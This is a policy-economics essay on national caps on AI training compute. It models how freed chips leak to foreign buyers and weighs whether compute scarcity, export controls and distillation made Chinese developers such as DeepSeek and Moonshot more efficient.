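Suppose the world buys Q chips a year, of which q go to countries without a cap. A cap then reduces purchases at home by D. With fewer buyers, the price falls by a fraction x, which has two effects. Foreign buyers purchase ηqx more chips, where η is the percentage rise in their purchases for each 1% fall in price. Manufacturers make εQx fewer, where ε is the percentage fall in production for each 1% fall in price. Together, these changes must account for all the chips that home buyers no longer want:

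D = ηqx + εQx

Dividing the extra foreign purchases by D gives the leakage rate L:

L = ηqx / D = ηq / (ηq + εQ)

The table uses Q = 100, q = 25 and η = 1, and assumes that a cap reduces home purchases by 3.

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Fall in price | Extra foreign purchases | Fall in production | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.3 | 2.7 | 11% |

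A q of 25 roughly matches Epoch AI's distribution of compute, but nobody seems to have measured the two elasticities for AI chips, so this example is not a forecast.

Carbon economists call the same mechanism the fuel-price channel. When some countries burn less coal or oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. A foundry has more reason than a coal mine's owner to accept a lower price, because the owner can leave coal in the ground and sell it later, while a foundry can't save unused capacity for later.

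The formula counts chips rather than training runs. Foreign buyers would use some of the extra chips to answer customers' requests, so leakage of training compute would be lower than the formula's estimate. But the formula also leaves out capped developers that buy chips for their own sites abroad. Their purchases would add to foreign demand and offset some of the fall in price.

### Other buyers at home

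The 100% figure assumes that no American buyer wants the chips that capped developers stop buying. But a training cap would still let American companies buy chips for inference. Epoch AI notes that the top frontier labs do not use much of the world's AI compute. Cloud companies, smaller developers and ordinary businesses could buy chips at the lower prices.

If h is the number of chips bought by home customers that the cap doesn't affect, and they respond to price as foreign buyers do, the formula becomes

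L = ηq / (η(q + h) + εQ)

Suppose 50 of the 75 chips sold at home go to such customers. With fixed supply, leakage is 33% instead of 100%, because two-thirds of the unwanted chips stay in the country. With an elasticity of 0.5, leakage is 20%.

These home purchases could weaken the cap in another way, since a company could later use chips bought for inference in prohibited training.

### Licences, charges and waiting lists

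Export licences can stop foreign purchases from rising when the price falls. Suppose 10 of the 25 foreign chips go to China and the government refuses to let that number grow. Only the buyers of the other 15 can then respond to the price:

| Rule | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on all home demand, free exports | 100% | 33% | 11% |
| Cap on all home demand, exports to China frozen | 100% | 23% | 7% |
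| Cap on home training, free exports | 33% | 20% | 9% |
| Cap on home training, exports to China frozen | 23% | 13% | 6% |

When supply is fixed and there are no other buyers at home, freezing exports to China doesn't reduce leakage, because the chips go to other countries. To stop this, the government would have to freeze exports to every country without a similar cap, which is close to what Sanders's data-centre bill proposes. The price would then keep falling until manufacturers cut production or other buyers at home bought the chips.

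The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule would have only partly frozen foreign purchases. For many countries it presumed approval up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Of these countries, only those below their caps could have bought more when prices fell. Current rules allow even more foreign buying, since American companies can still ship chips to Canada and most of Europe without a licence.

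Licensing decisions have recently affected China's chip supply more than small price changes could. The United States approved exports of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba tried and failed to get 1.12 million chips for Southeast Asia. Those chips would have roughly matched all the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026).

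An existing condition on US export licences could increase leakage under a cap. To get a licence to sell H200s to China, an exporter must show that the sale won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*. If a cap made those customers buy fewer chips, exporters could meet the condition more easily. To keep sales to China from rising as a result, the government would have to change the condition or refuse licences for other reasons.

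A charge on exports could also limit leakage. If supply elasticity is 0.5 and the cap removes 3 chips from home demand, the price at home has to fall by 6% for production to fall by the same 3 chips. A new charge of a little over 6% would keep the price to foreign buyers where it was, so they would have no reason to buy more.

The 25% charge that the United States imposed on H200 chips bound for China is a model for a wider charge on chip exports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but this charge was an import duty on chips that first had to pass through the United States for inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Applying it to all chip exports would require sending far more foreign-made chips through the United States.

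The formula also assumes that the price falls until all the chips sell. During a shortage, a supplier may instead keep its price unchanged and sell the chips from a cancelled order to the next buyer on its waiting list. If foreign customers get a quarter of those chips, leakage is 25%. If the supplier gives priority to a large foreign contract, leakage could be close to 100%.

Foreign demand for chips is large. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* an agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. A seller might still favour its large American customers because it will want to keep them after the cap ends. The US government could also require it to serve them first.

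### How fast supply can respond

Evidence from 2026 suggests that manufacturers could do little to increase production within a year. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports that TSMC was using all its capacity for the advanced 3- and 5-nanometre chips used in AI servers. UDN's *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率* (2026) quotes the analyst Lu Hsing-chih, who expected TSMC's overall factory use to reach 100% by the end of the year. He argued that TSMC could grow in 2027 only by adding capacity, and that its investment might rise from $62 billion to $93 billion or more.

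Memory prices support the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2026, the price of flash memory rose by about 16% while shipments rose by 6%, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in Q3 2026* (2026). Dividing the rise in shipments by the rise in price gives an elasticity of about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the extra output must have come from expansion already under way. Flash is also used for storage and differs from the memory in AI chips, though it faces the same boom in demand.

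DRAM is a closer comparison. Sales rose from $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ZDNet Korea, *SK하이닉스, 3분기 연속 D램 점유율 1위 수성*, 2025) to more than $192.6 billion a year later (Megaobzor, *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*, 2026). Both figures come from the research firm TrendForce, which attributes the latest quarter's growth mainly to higher prices. If output grew 25% over the year, the average price rose 3.7-fold, which implies an elasticity below 0.2.

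These figures show how production responded to rising demand, whereas a cap would reduce demand. But production would probably respond weakly to a small fall in demand too. Chipmakers whose factories are full and whose prices are very high have good reason to keep those factories running when the price drops by a few percent. If they still have unfilled orders, the price may not drop at all.

However, the supply of AI chips could fall faster than the overall chip supply, because factories can switch products. In the second quarter of 2026, ordinary DRAM prices rose sharply while HBM prices were lower than a year earlier, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). A memory maker that lost HBM orders could use its wafers for ordinary DRAM instead of selling HBM cheaply abroad. TSMC could likewise use some of its advanced capacity for phone and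 computer chips.

Over several years, supply is much more flexible. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, quarterly sales in two years would be about six times today's, and many of the factories needed to make those chips don't exist yet. If manufacturers expected an American cap to last, they would build fewer factories. Long-term contracts would delay the adjustment. SK hynix, for example, has already committed at least half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity to 14 large customers, according to UA.News.

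A supply elasticity between 0 and 0.5 therefore seems reasonable for the first year of a cap. In the model, that gives leakage of 20 to 33% if exports are unrestricted and the cap covers only training. If other domestic buyers took none of the chips freed by the cap, leakage would be 33 to 100%. An elasticity of 2 is plausible after several years, and leakage would then be around 10%. So a surprise cap would cause more leakage at first than one that manufacturers had time to plan for.

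### A limit set by the US, the EU or one state

A smaller jurisdiction has a larger market outside its control. The table applies the first version of the formula to three governments, with free exports and η = 1. Figures for individual American states are scarce, so the last row is hypothetical.

| Limit set by | Chips bought elsewhere, out of 100 | Leakage at ε = 0.5 | Leakage at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
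| United States | 25 | 33% | 11% |
| EU | 95 | 66% | 32% |
| State with 10% of world compute | 90 | 64% | 31% |

The leakage rate is higher for the EU, but fewer chips are involved. Even if the EU stopped buying AI chips, it would free up only about 5 of every 100 sold worldwide. Buyers elsewhere would take about two-thirds of those, which would raise their purchases by about 3.5%. A smaller percentage cut in the United States could free up many more chips.

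The governments also differ in what they can do about leakage. The United States can refuse export licences for most of the chips its developers no longer buy. EU governments have no similar power over chips that an American company designs and a Taiwanese one manufactures. The Netherlands can withhold ASML's machines, but that would mainly affect chip production in later years and would hurt manufacturers in allied countries.

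Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that the EU's strength comes from its power over a market that developers want to serve. In an October 2023 census of large public cloud services, they found nine regions where customers could rent H100s, eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. A European cap on training could therefore restrict few of the best chips, but a condition on selling models in Europe could affect developers anywhere.

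Most of the leakage from an American state's cap would probably go to other states, so total American compute could stay almost the same. That may matter little to a state worried about electricity or water, but it would defeat a cap meant to slow frontier AI.

### How fast China is weakening the chokepoints

The United States has less power over the chip market if buyers can get good chips from China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output amounts to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, the share is at most 6%.

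CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* also reaches 4%, using a different method. CFR assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive, but still expected Huawei's share to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia's output would grow faster.

Memory is the main constraint for now. Epoch AI divides Huawei's 2026 production as follows:

| Source of memory | Huawei chips |
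|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, in an older chip | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Smuggled HBM, in the newest chip | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. This estimate could understate total Chinese production, because other companies, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips and compete with Huawei for the same memory.

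Epoch AI considers Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) two generations behind, while Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts it one generation behind and forecasts that CXMT will reach the next generation in 2027. The gap in quantity is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese manufacturers.

That gap is closing quickly and could fall to 11 times by 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory could grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Even with more memory, Huawei would be held back because its foundry, SMIC, can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for them until after 2030.

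Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system, but its software is less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it returned to Nvidia chips. Chinese developers short of Nvidia chips now have a strong reason to help improve Huawei's software, so the difficulty may not last.

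Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also understates what China can do with the chips it has. On the assumptions used earlier, 880,000 H100-equivalents could complete about eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips are a version designed for inference, but even without them, the remaining 500,000 or so H100-equivalents could in theory complete five such runs. American export controls can therefore limit how many large models China trains and how widely it uses them, but they probably can't stop it from training any.

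Huawei is a poor alternative for an American developer that wants to train outside American control. Chinese factories can barely keep up with orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario. That is 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but it could be enough to supply some foreign buyers.

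China might also decline to buy the chips that an American cap made available. Tom's Hardware reports that, after the United States approved H200 sales in late 2025, Chinese regulators considered limiting imports and making buyers invest in Chinese chips too. Cheaper Nvidia chips would threaten Huawei's sales more, so Beijing might tighten such limits under an American cap. The leakage rate would then depend partly on Chinese industrial policy.

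Egan warns that relying too heavily on restrictions could alienate allies and encourage them to support other chip suppliers. She recommends keeping the most capable infrastructure in the United States and its closest allies while selling partners enough compute to discourage them from looking elsewhere. Under an American training cap, those sales would send more chips abroad just as demand at home fell. Blocking them would reduce leakage for a few years but give other countries more reason to buy Chinese chips once Huawei had enough to sell.

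## Whether scarce compute makes developers more efficient

Huawei can't replace most of the chips that American export controls deny to Chinese developers, so those developers need better training methods to keep up. But methods improve even without a limit on compute, so the amount of lost compute they can replace doesn't show whether scarcity makes developers find them sooner.

### How fast compute requirements fall

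Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls each year. Barnett uses a factor of about 3 a year, from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate of 6 a year, with a range from 1 to 50.

They began by combining results from 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then assumed that

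C = k ln F + b

where C is a model's capability and F is its training compute. The number k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods. Models in one family share methods and data, so comparing the small ones with the large ones gives k. In three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

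Most of the uncertainty comes from k, because each family had only four models. The Llama 2 family alone implies a factor of 4 a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, a result that Ho and colleagues distrust. If they follow the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9. The 2024 study measured how well models predict text, whereas benchmark scores also improve with later training in reasoning, which may explain part of the gap between 3 and 6.

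The trend can also mislead anyone planning a cap because some gains depend on the size of the training run. The 2024 study found that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested important innovations from that period on small models and could explain less than a 10-fold gain. Innovations it didn't test might add another factor of 10 at most, for a total gain of under 100-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Savings also overlap. The tested innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain together, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7-fold.

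Much of the rest appears only in larger runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the same experiments, it was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. A developer that increases its compute therefore gains more efficiency from an existing invention, and this appears in the statistics as algorithmic progress. A cap that stopped training runs from growing would stop that part of the trend.

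A capped frontier developer might still improve its efficiency by more than 1.5-fold a year. Even with one-tenth of its planned compute, it would train at a scale far above those experiments and keep most of the gains it already had. The experiments also leave out methods introduced after 2023, including training in reasoning. But a forecast that extends the 3-fold or 6-fold trend under a cap is probably too optimistic.

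### A developer held to one-tenth of its compute

Suppose a cap holds a developer to one-tenth of the compute it had planned to use on a model. If the compute needed for that model falls by a factor of g each year, the developer reaches its original target after

ln 10 / ln g years

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Time to reach the original target |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Upper limit from tests on small models | 5.7 years |
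| 3-fold | Figure used by Barnett | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 1.3 years |
| 9-fold | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 1 year |

By then, though, the developer would have moved on to larger models without the cap. Suppose its compute would have grown 4.5-fold a year, in line with the growth estimates cited earlier. If methods improved 6-fold a year, the developer would be about two and a half years behind where it would have been after four years of the cap. At 3-fold a year, it would be more than three years behind.

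On the capability scale built by Ho and colleagues, the most capable models have gained about 0.55 points a year. Better methods alone would give about 0.3 points a year, so as a rough estimate, a developer whose compute stopped growing would keep a little over half its normal pace. By the earlier formula, if that developer started six to 12 months ahead of an unrestricted rival, it would stay ahead for about 13 to 26 months. But estimates of progress at constant compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the developer could keep between a fifth and nine-tenths of its pace.

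### Why an unlimited rival stays ahead

A developer can reach an old performance target without catching up with its competitors. Pilz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two effects of better methods and cheaper chips. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same spending buys a better model, which helps the largest spenders too.

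Suppose a capped developer has 10 units of compute, a foreign rival has 100, and methods improve 6-fold each year for both. After a year, the capped developer can do what once took 60 units, and the rival can do what once took 600. After about 1.3 years, the capped developer matches the rival's original model, but by then the rival has a model that would once have taken 1,000 units. The rival is still ten times ahead and is the first to discover any new capability that appears along the way.

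If a useful capability appears abruptly at some level of performance, only the uncapped rival can offer it until methods improve further. Even a small lead may be worth a lot in fields such as automated trading, where being slightly better is enough to win. But on some tasks, performance gets so high that further improvement is worth little, as with handwritten digits, which computers could recognise with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. On such tasks, the capped developer eventually gets close enough that customers don't care about the difference.

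Pilz and colleagues assume that spending stays constant and that everyone has equal access to better methods. In practice the largest spenders have increased their spending faster and developed private methods, both of which widen the gap. They also assume that developers can use only the models they train themselves. If the rival publishes its weights or lets others copy its model's abilities through distillation, the gap narrows.

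To overtake its rival, a capped developer therefore needs methods that the rival doesn't have or that help the rival less.

### What research could continue under a cap

Barnett found that about half of 36 innovations could have been developed under very tight compute caps, which suggests that capped developers could keep inventing such methods. He simulated two kinds of cap, one on the total operations a researcher can use over a period (for example, 10^21 FLOP a month) and one on the hardware a researcher may own (for example, five H100s).

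A cap on total operations and a cap on hardware would block different research. The experiments that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight older chips. Under the assumptions used earlier, eight H100s could repeat all of them in about three and a half hours. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's training across many chips, took almost no operations to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so a cap of eight H100s would have blocked it even though a cap on total operations would not.

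Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because they already have enough hardware for this kind of research. But he counts innovations without weighing how much compute each one saves, so the Transformer counts the same as a small change to the training procedure. Also, a method that takes little compute to invent does not necessarily help developers who train with little compute, as the Transformer shows.

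Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, the University of Chicago team discussed earlier, tested this distinction on small language models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They measured an innovation's gain by dividing the compute the old method needs by the compute the new one needs to reach the same performance. Methods that should help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. Methods that should help mainly at large scale made the smallest models worse, and matched the old methods only as the models grew.

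They classify the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of a model for each token, as methods that help mainly when developers have more compute. They estimate gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer and about 7-fold for mixture of experts. Under a cap, developers could thus still make many small savings but would gain less from the methods that save the most. The experiments used only two model sizes, both tiny by current standards, so they can't show how much efficiency developers would lose under a cap at 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP.

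### Replacing experiments with researchers

A developer short of compute can hire more researchers to design better experiments and choose among them more carefully. How well this works depends on the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers can't make up for missing compute at all, and if it is above 1, they can replace it fairly easily.

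*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff from how four developers (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their mix of the two as compute became cheaper relative to wages. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. One version of the model gives an elasticity of 2.58. The other, which measures compute by how many experiments a developer can run near the size of its largest model, gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

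If a developer loses 90% of its research compute, and compute and labour were equally important beforehand, an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 means that its research effort falls to about 46% of the previous level. It can restore the full amount by employing two and a half times as many researchers. With an elasticity of zero, its research effort falls to 10% and hiring doesn't help.

Even in the pessimistic version of the model, a capped developer may be able to run as many near-frontier experiments as before. The number depends on research compute divided by training compute, and if a cap cuts both to one-tenth, the ratio stays the same. These experiments would be near the scale of the developer's own models, so it would have trouble only if it wanted to learn what works at the scale of an uncapped rival. Chinese developers trying to match American models are in roughly that position.

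Neither estimate deserves much weight. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The study also had no direct figures for research compute, so it assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially unreliable.

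### The DeepSeek case

DeepSeek, which grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the usual example of scarcity producing efficiency. It published its V3 model in December 2024 and released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on 20 January 2025. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

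V3's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China with slower links between chips. Sanderson and colleagues compare this with Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which took about 11 times as many chip-hours (30.84 million, on H100s) and performed about as well as V3 or worse.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argues that DeepSeek's engineers concentrated on training models efficiently because they lacked easy access to unlimited computing power. This is the weak version of the Porter hypothesis, applied to a rule imposed from abroad. Some evidence supports this explanation. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Its engineers also designed V3's training to reduce delays from moving data between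 chips, as one would expect from a company with H800s.

But much of that engineering recovers time that the slower links would otherwise waste. It lets the same chips complete more operations per second but doesn't reduce the number of operations V3 needs, so compute intensity, as defined here, doesn't change. Other features of V3, especially its mixture-of-experts design, did reduce that number.

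DeepSeek might also have been efficient without the controls. Gregory Allen of CSIS told a House committee that the company's methods show the influence of High-Flyer, the trading firm behind it, and that such firms often run their own data centres and look for unusual ways to make them faster.

### The general trend

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejects the idea that controls backfired by making Chinese companies more efficient. It points out that American companies also constantly improve performance within fixed compute budgets, which has produced smaller models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To show that the controls had this effect, one would have to show that DeepSeek improved faster than developers that could buy any chips they wanted.

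The comparison with Llama doesn't show this. Meta released Llama 3.1 about five months before V3. If efficiency ordinarily improves 3- to 6-fold a year, those five months account for a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, which leaves a 5- to 7-fold difference. Meta had also chosen a design that uses every parameter for every token, although mixture of experts was already well known. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that this choice alone could account for about a 7-fold difference. The two factors can't simply be multiplied, because the general trend includes the spread of mixture of experts. Even so, an unrestricted developer could have made most of the same savings with published methods.

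Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and speculatively estimates that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much training compute as R1. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, a tenfold cut in compute lowers capability by k × ln 10, or about 0.39 points, which the best models gain in roughly eight months.

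This is close to Amodei's estimate that Chinese models are six to 12 months behind. Chinese developers could therefore be using ordinary methods, with no special response to scarcity, and be about as far behind as their smaller compute budgets would imply. The calculation is crude, because the predicted lag ranges from six to ten months across the three values of k and Amodei's estimate is informal. Still, it makes Chinese developers' ability to keep up much less puzzling.

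Changes over time would be more informative. If the controls had made Chinese developers improve their methods faster than American ones, Chinese models should have gained on American models after accounting for differences in compute. Epoch AI finds that the capability gap has stayed fairly stable while the gap in training compute has grown somewhat, which could mean that Chinese methods have improved faster. But the data on compute are poor, and Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the gap in total compute hasn't changed much.

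### Undisclosed and rented chips

A developer looks more efficient than it is if it used more chips than it reported. For V3's final training run, this can be partly checked. DeepSeek published the weights, so anyone can confirm that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token. It reported training on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb given earlier, that takes

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

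The reported chip-hours would produce that total if the H800s ran at about 33% of their maximum 16-bit speed, which is plausible. The figure could be badly wrong only if DeepSeek misreported both the number of tokens and the hours. Epoch AI still thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated. The chip-hours cover training but not the earlier research and failed experiments, where undisclosed chips would be much harder to detect.

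The problem is worse for the models of 2026. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57.1 on a widely used index of model performance. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9. But there seems to be no public figure for K3's training compute, which may include compute from the chips in Thailand, so its strong score isn't evidence of efficiency. K3's size suggests that Moonshot found a way to build a very large model despite the controls.

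### Distillation and Kimi K3

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that a competitor has already spent. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which shows how much ability can transfer:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Mathematics test (MATH) | Science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
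| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model keeps nearly all of its teacher's ability in mathematics but loses much of it in science. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold in science and a hundredfold or more in mathematics. Across many kinds of tasks, it expects a several-fold saving, which is probably not enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. Developers still need large-scale training by trial and error to teach a model to reason in new situations.

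The most prominent accusation came from Michael Kratsios of the White House. Six days after Moonshot launched K3, he posted that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* reports that he also claimed the company had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. The day before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones, and that the government could impose sanctions.

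Some public evidence supports this. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. K3's training data therefore probably included text from Claude. The finding doesn't show which version of Claude the text came from, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately, since Claude's answers also appear on public websites.

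Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. Hamit (2026), in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*, reports that some experts doubt Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. But Moonshot could have used earlier versions of Claude. In February, Anthropic accused the company of generating more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fraudulent accounts.

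If those exchanges averaged 1,000 to 10,000 tokens each, they contained 3.4 to 34 billion tokens. Epoch AI says about 4 billion were enough to distil R1, so this was enough to noticeably improve a model's later training, but it was far less than the trillions of tokens used in pre-training. Distillation could explain some of K3's skill at particular tasks, but Moonshot still had to pre-train the model.

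Better evidence that distillation matters came when American companies made it harder. In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.AI). Zhipu then missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a delay that a person familiar with the matter attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot reportedly switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026).

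These accounts come from anonymous sources, and training runs fall behind schedule for many reasons. If the accounts are right, part of the apparent efficiency of Chinese models depended on access to American ones. The controls may still have encouraged distillation, because it is more attractive to a company short of chips.

### Copying published methods

Chinese developers also save compute by using methods that others have published. Barnett's catalogue includes 17 innovations behind DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek developed only five of them. That share probably overstates its contribution, because developers tend to cite their own work. The other 12 came from elsewhere, so chip controls on China can't be the main reason they exist, though scarcity may have made DeepSeek quicker to adopt them.

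Developers can copy a competitor's advance quickly. After OpenAI released o1, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute. Once one company has shown that something is possible, others know it is worth trying. They still have to work out the details, though, and Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

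American developers were also free to use techniques that DeepSeek published, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. If the controls did cause such inventions, the controls may have helped American companies as well as Chinese ones. Both sides would then benefit from what Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect, and the developer with more compute would keep its lead.

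Epoch AI thinks developers with less compute are probably slower to find new methods, if anything. Companies with more compute can test more ideas and pay higher salaries. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of it, developed many of the most important advances, including the Transformer and reasoning models. A company with little compute does have reason to take risks on unusual methods, while a failed experiment costs more on a very large training run.

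### What developers expect from the November 2026 rule

More recent evidence about the rule on remote access suggests that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, doesn't expect efficiency to fully offset a loss of compute. A person familiar with the company's operations said that it normally has six months between major releases but expects this to become 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute, and that Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027. The same person said that capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall.

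Moonshot's reported plans are mostly about getting more compute. It has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe and intends to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. It is presumably working on its methods too, but its forecast suggests it doesn't expect better methods to close the gap within a year. A company might exaggerate the harm from a rule it dislikes, so the forecast is weak evidence about the size of the delay.

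The best current example of a claimed saving is Zhipu's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November. Zhipu said that a new design let this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion. If the claim is correct and the models are otherwise similar, that is a 2.7- to 4-fold saving in parameters. But Zhipu released the model four days after the rule took effect, so it must have developed the design before then. It also planned to give GLM-5.5 roughly 3 trillion parameters, which suggests that it saw better methods as an addition to scale, not a replacement for it.

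The rule will affect companies differently. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, some of which train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of overseas compute to affect mainly the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. He expects safeguards against distillation to affect later training, and therefore smaller updates.

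### A study that could measure the effect

No published study appears to have measured whether chip controls changed the efficiency of AI training. The closest is probably *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), which compares Chinese companies subject to export controls with similar companies that aren't. But it estimates the effect on companies' finances, which can differ from the effect on efficiency. A developer's profits could fall while its methods improved, or rise because the Chinese government helped it.

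The November rule makes a better study possible, because it should hit some Chinese developers much harder than others. Researchers could estimate

b = company effect + period effect + β × (exposure × after) + error

Here b is the quality of a developer's methods, as defined by Ho and colleagues. Exposure is the share of training compute that the developer rented abroad before the rule, and "after" is 1 once the rule applies and 0 before. The company effect removes lasting differences between developers, such as DeepSeek's background in trading, and the period effect removes progress that all developers share. If β were 0.1, a developer that had rented all its compute abroad would have cut its compute needs by an extra factor of e^(0.1/0.168), or about 1.8, compared with one that had rented none. A β near zero would suggest that scarcity didn't speed up efficiency gains.

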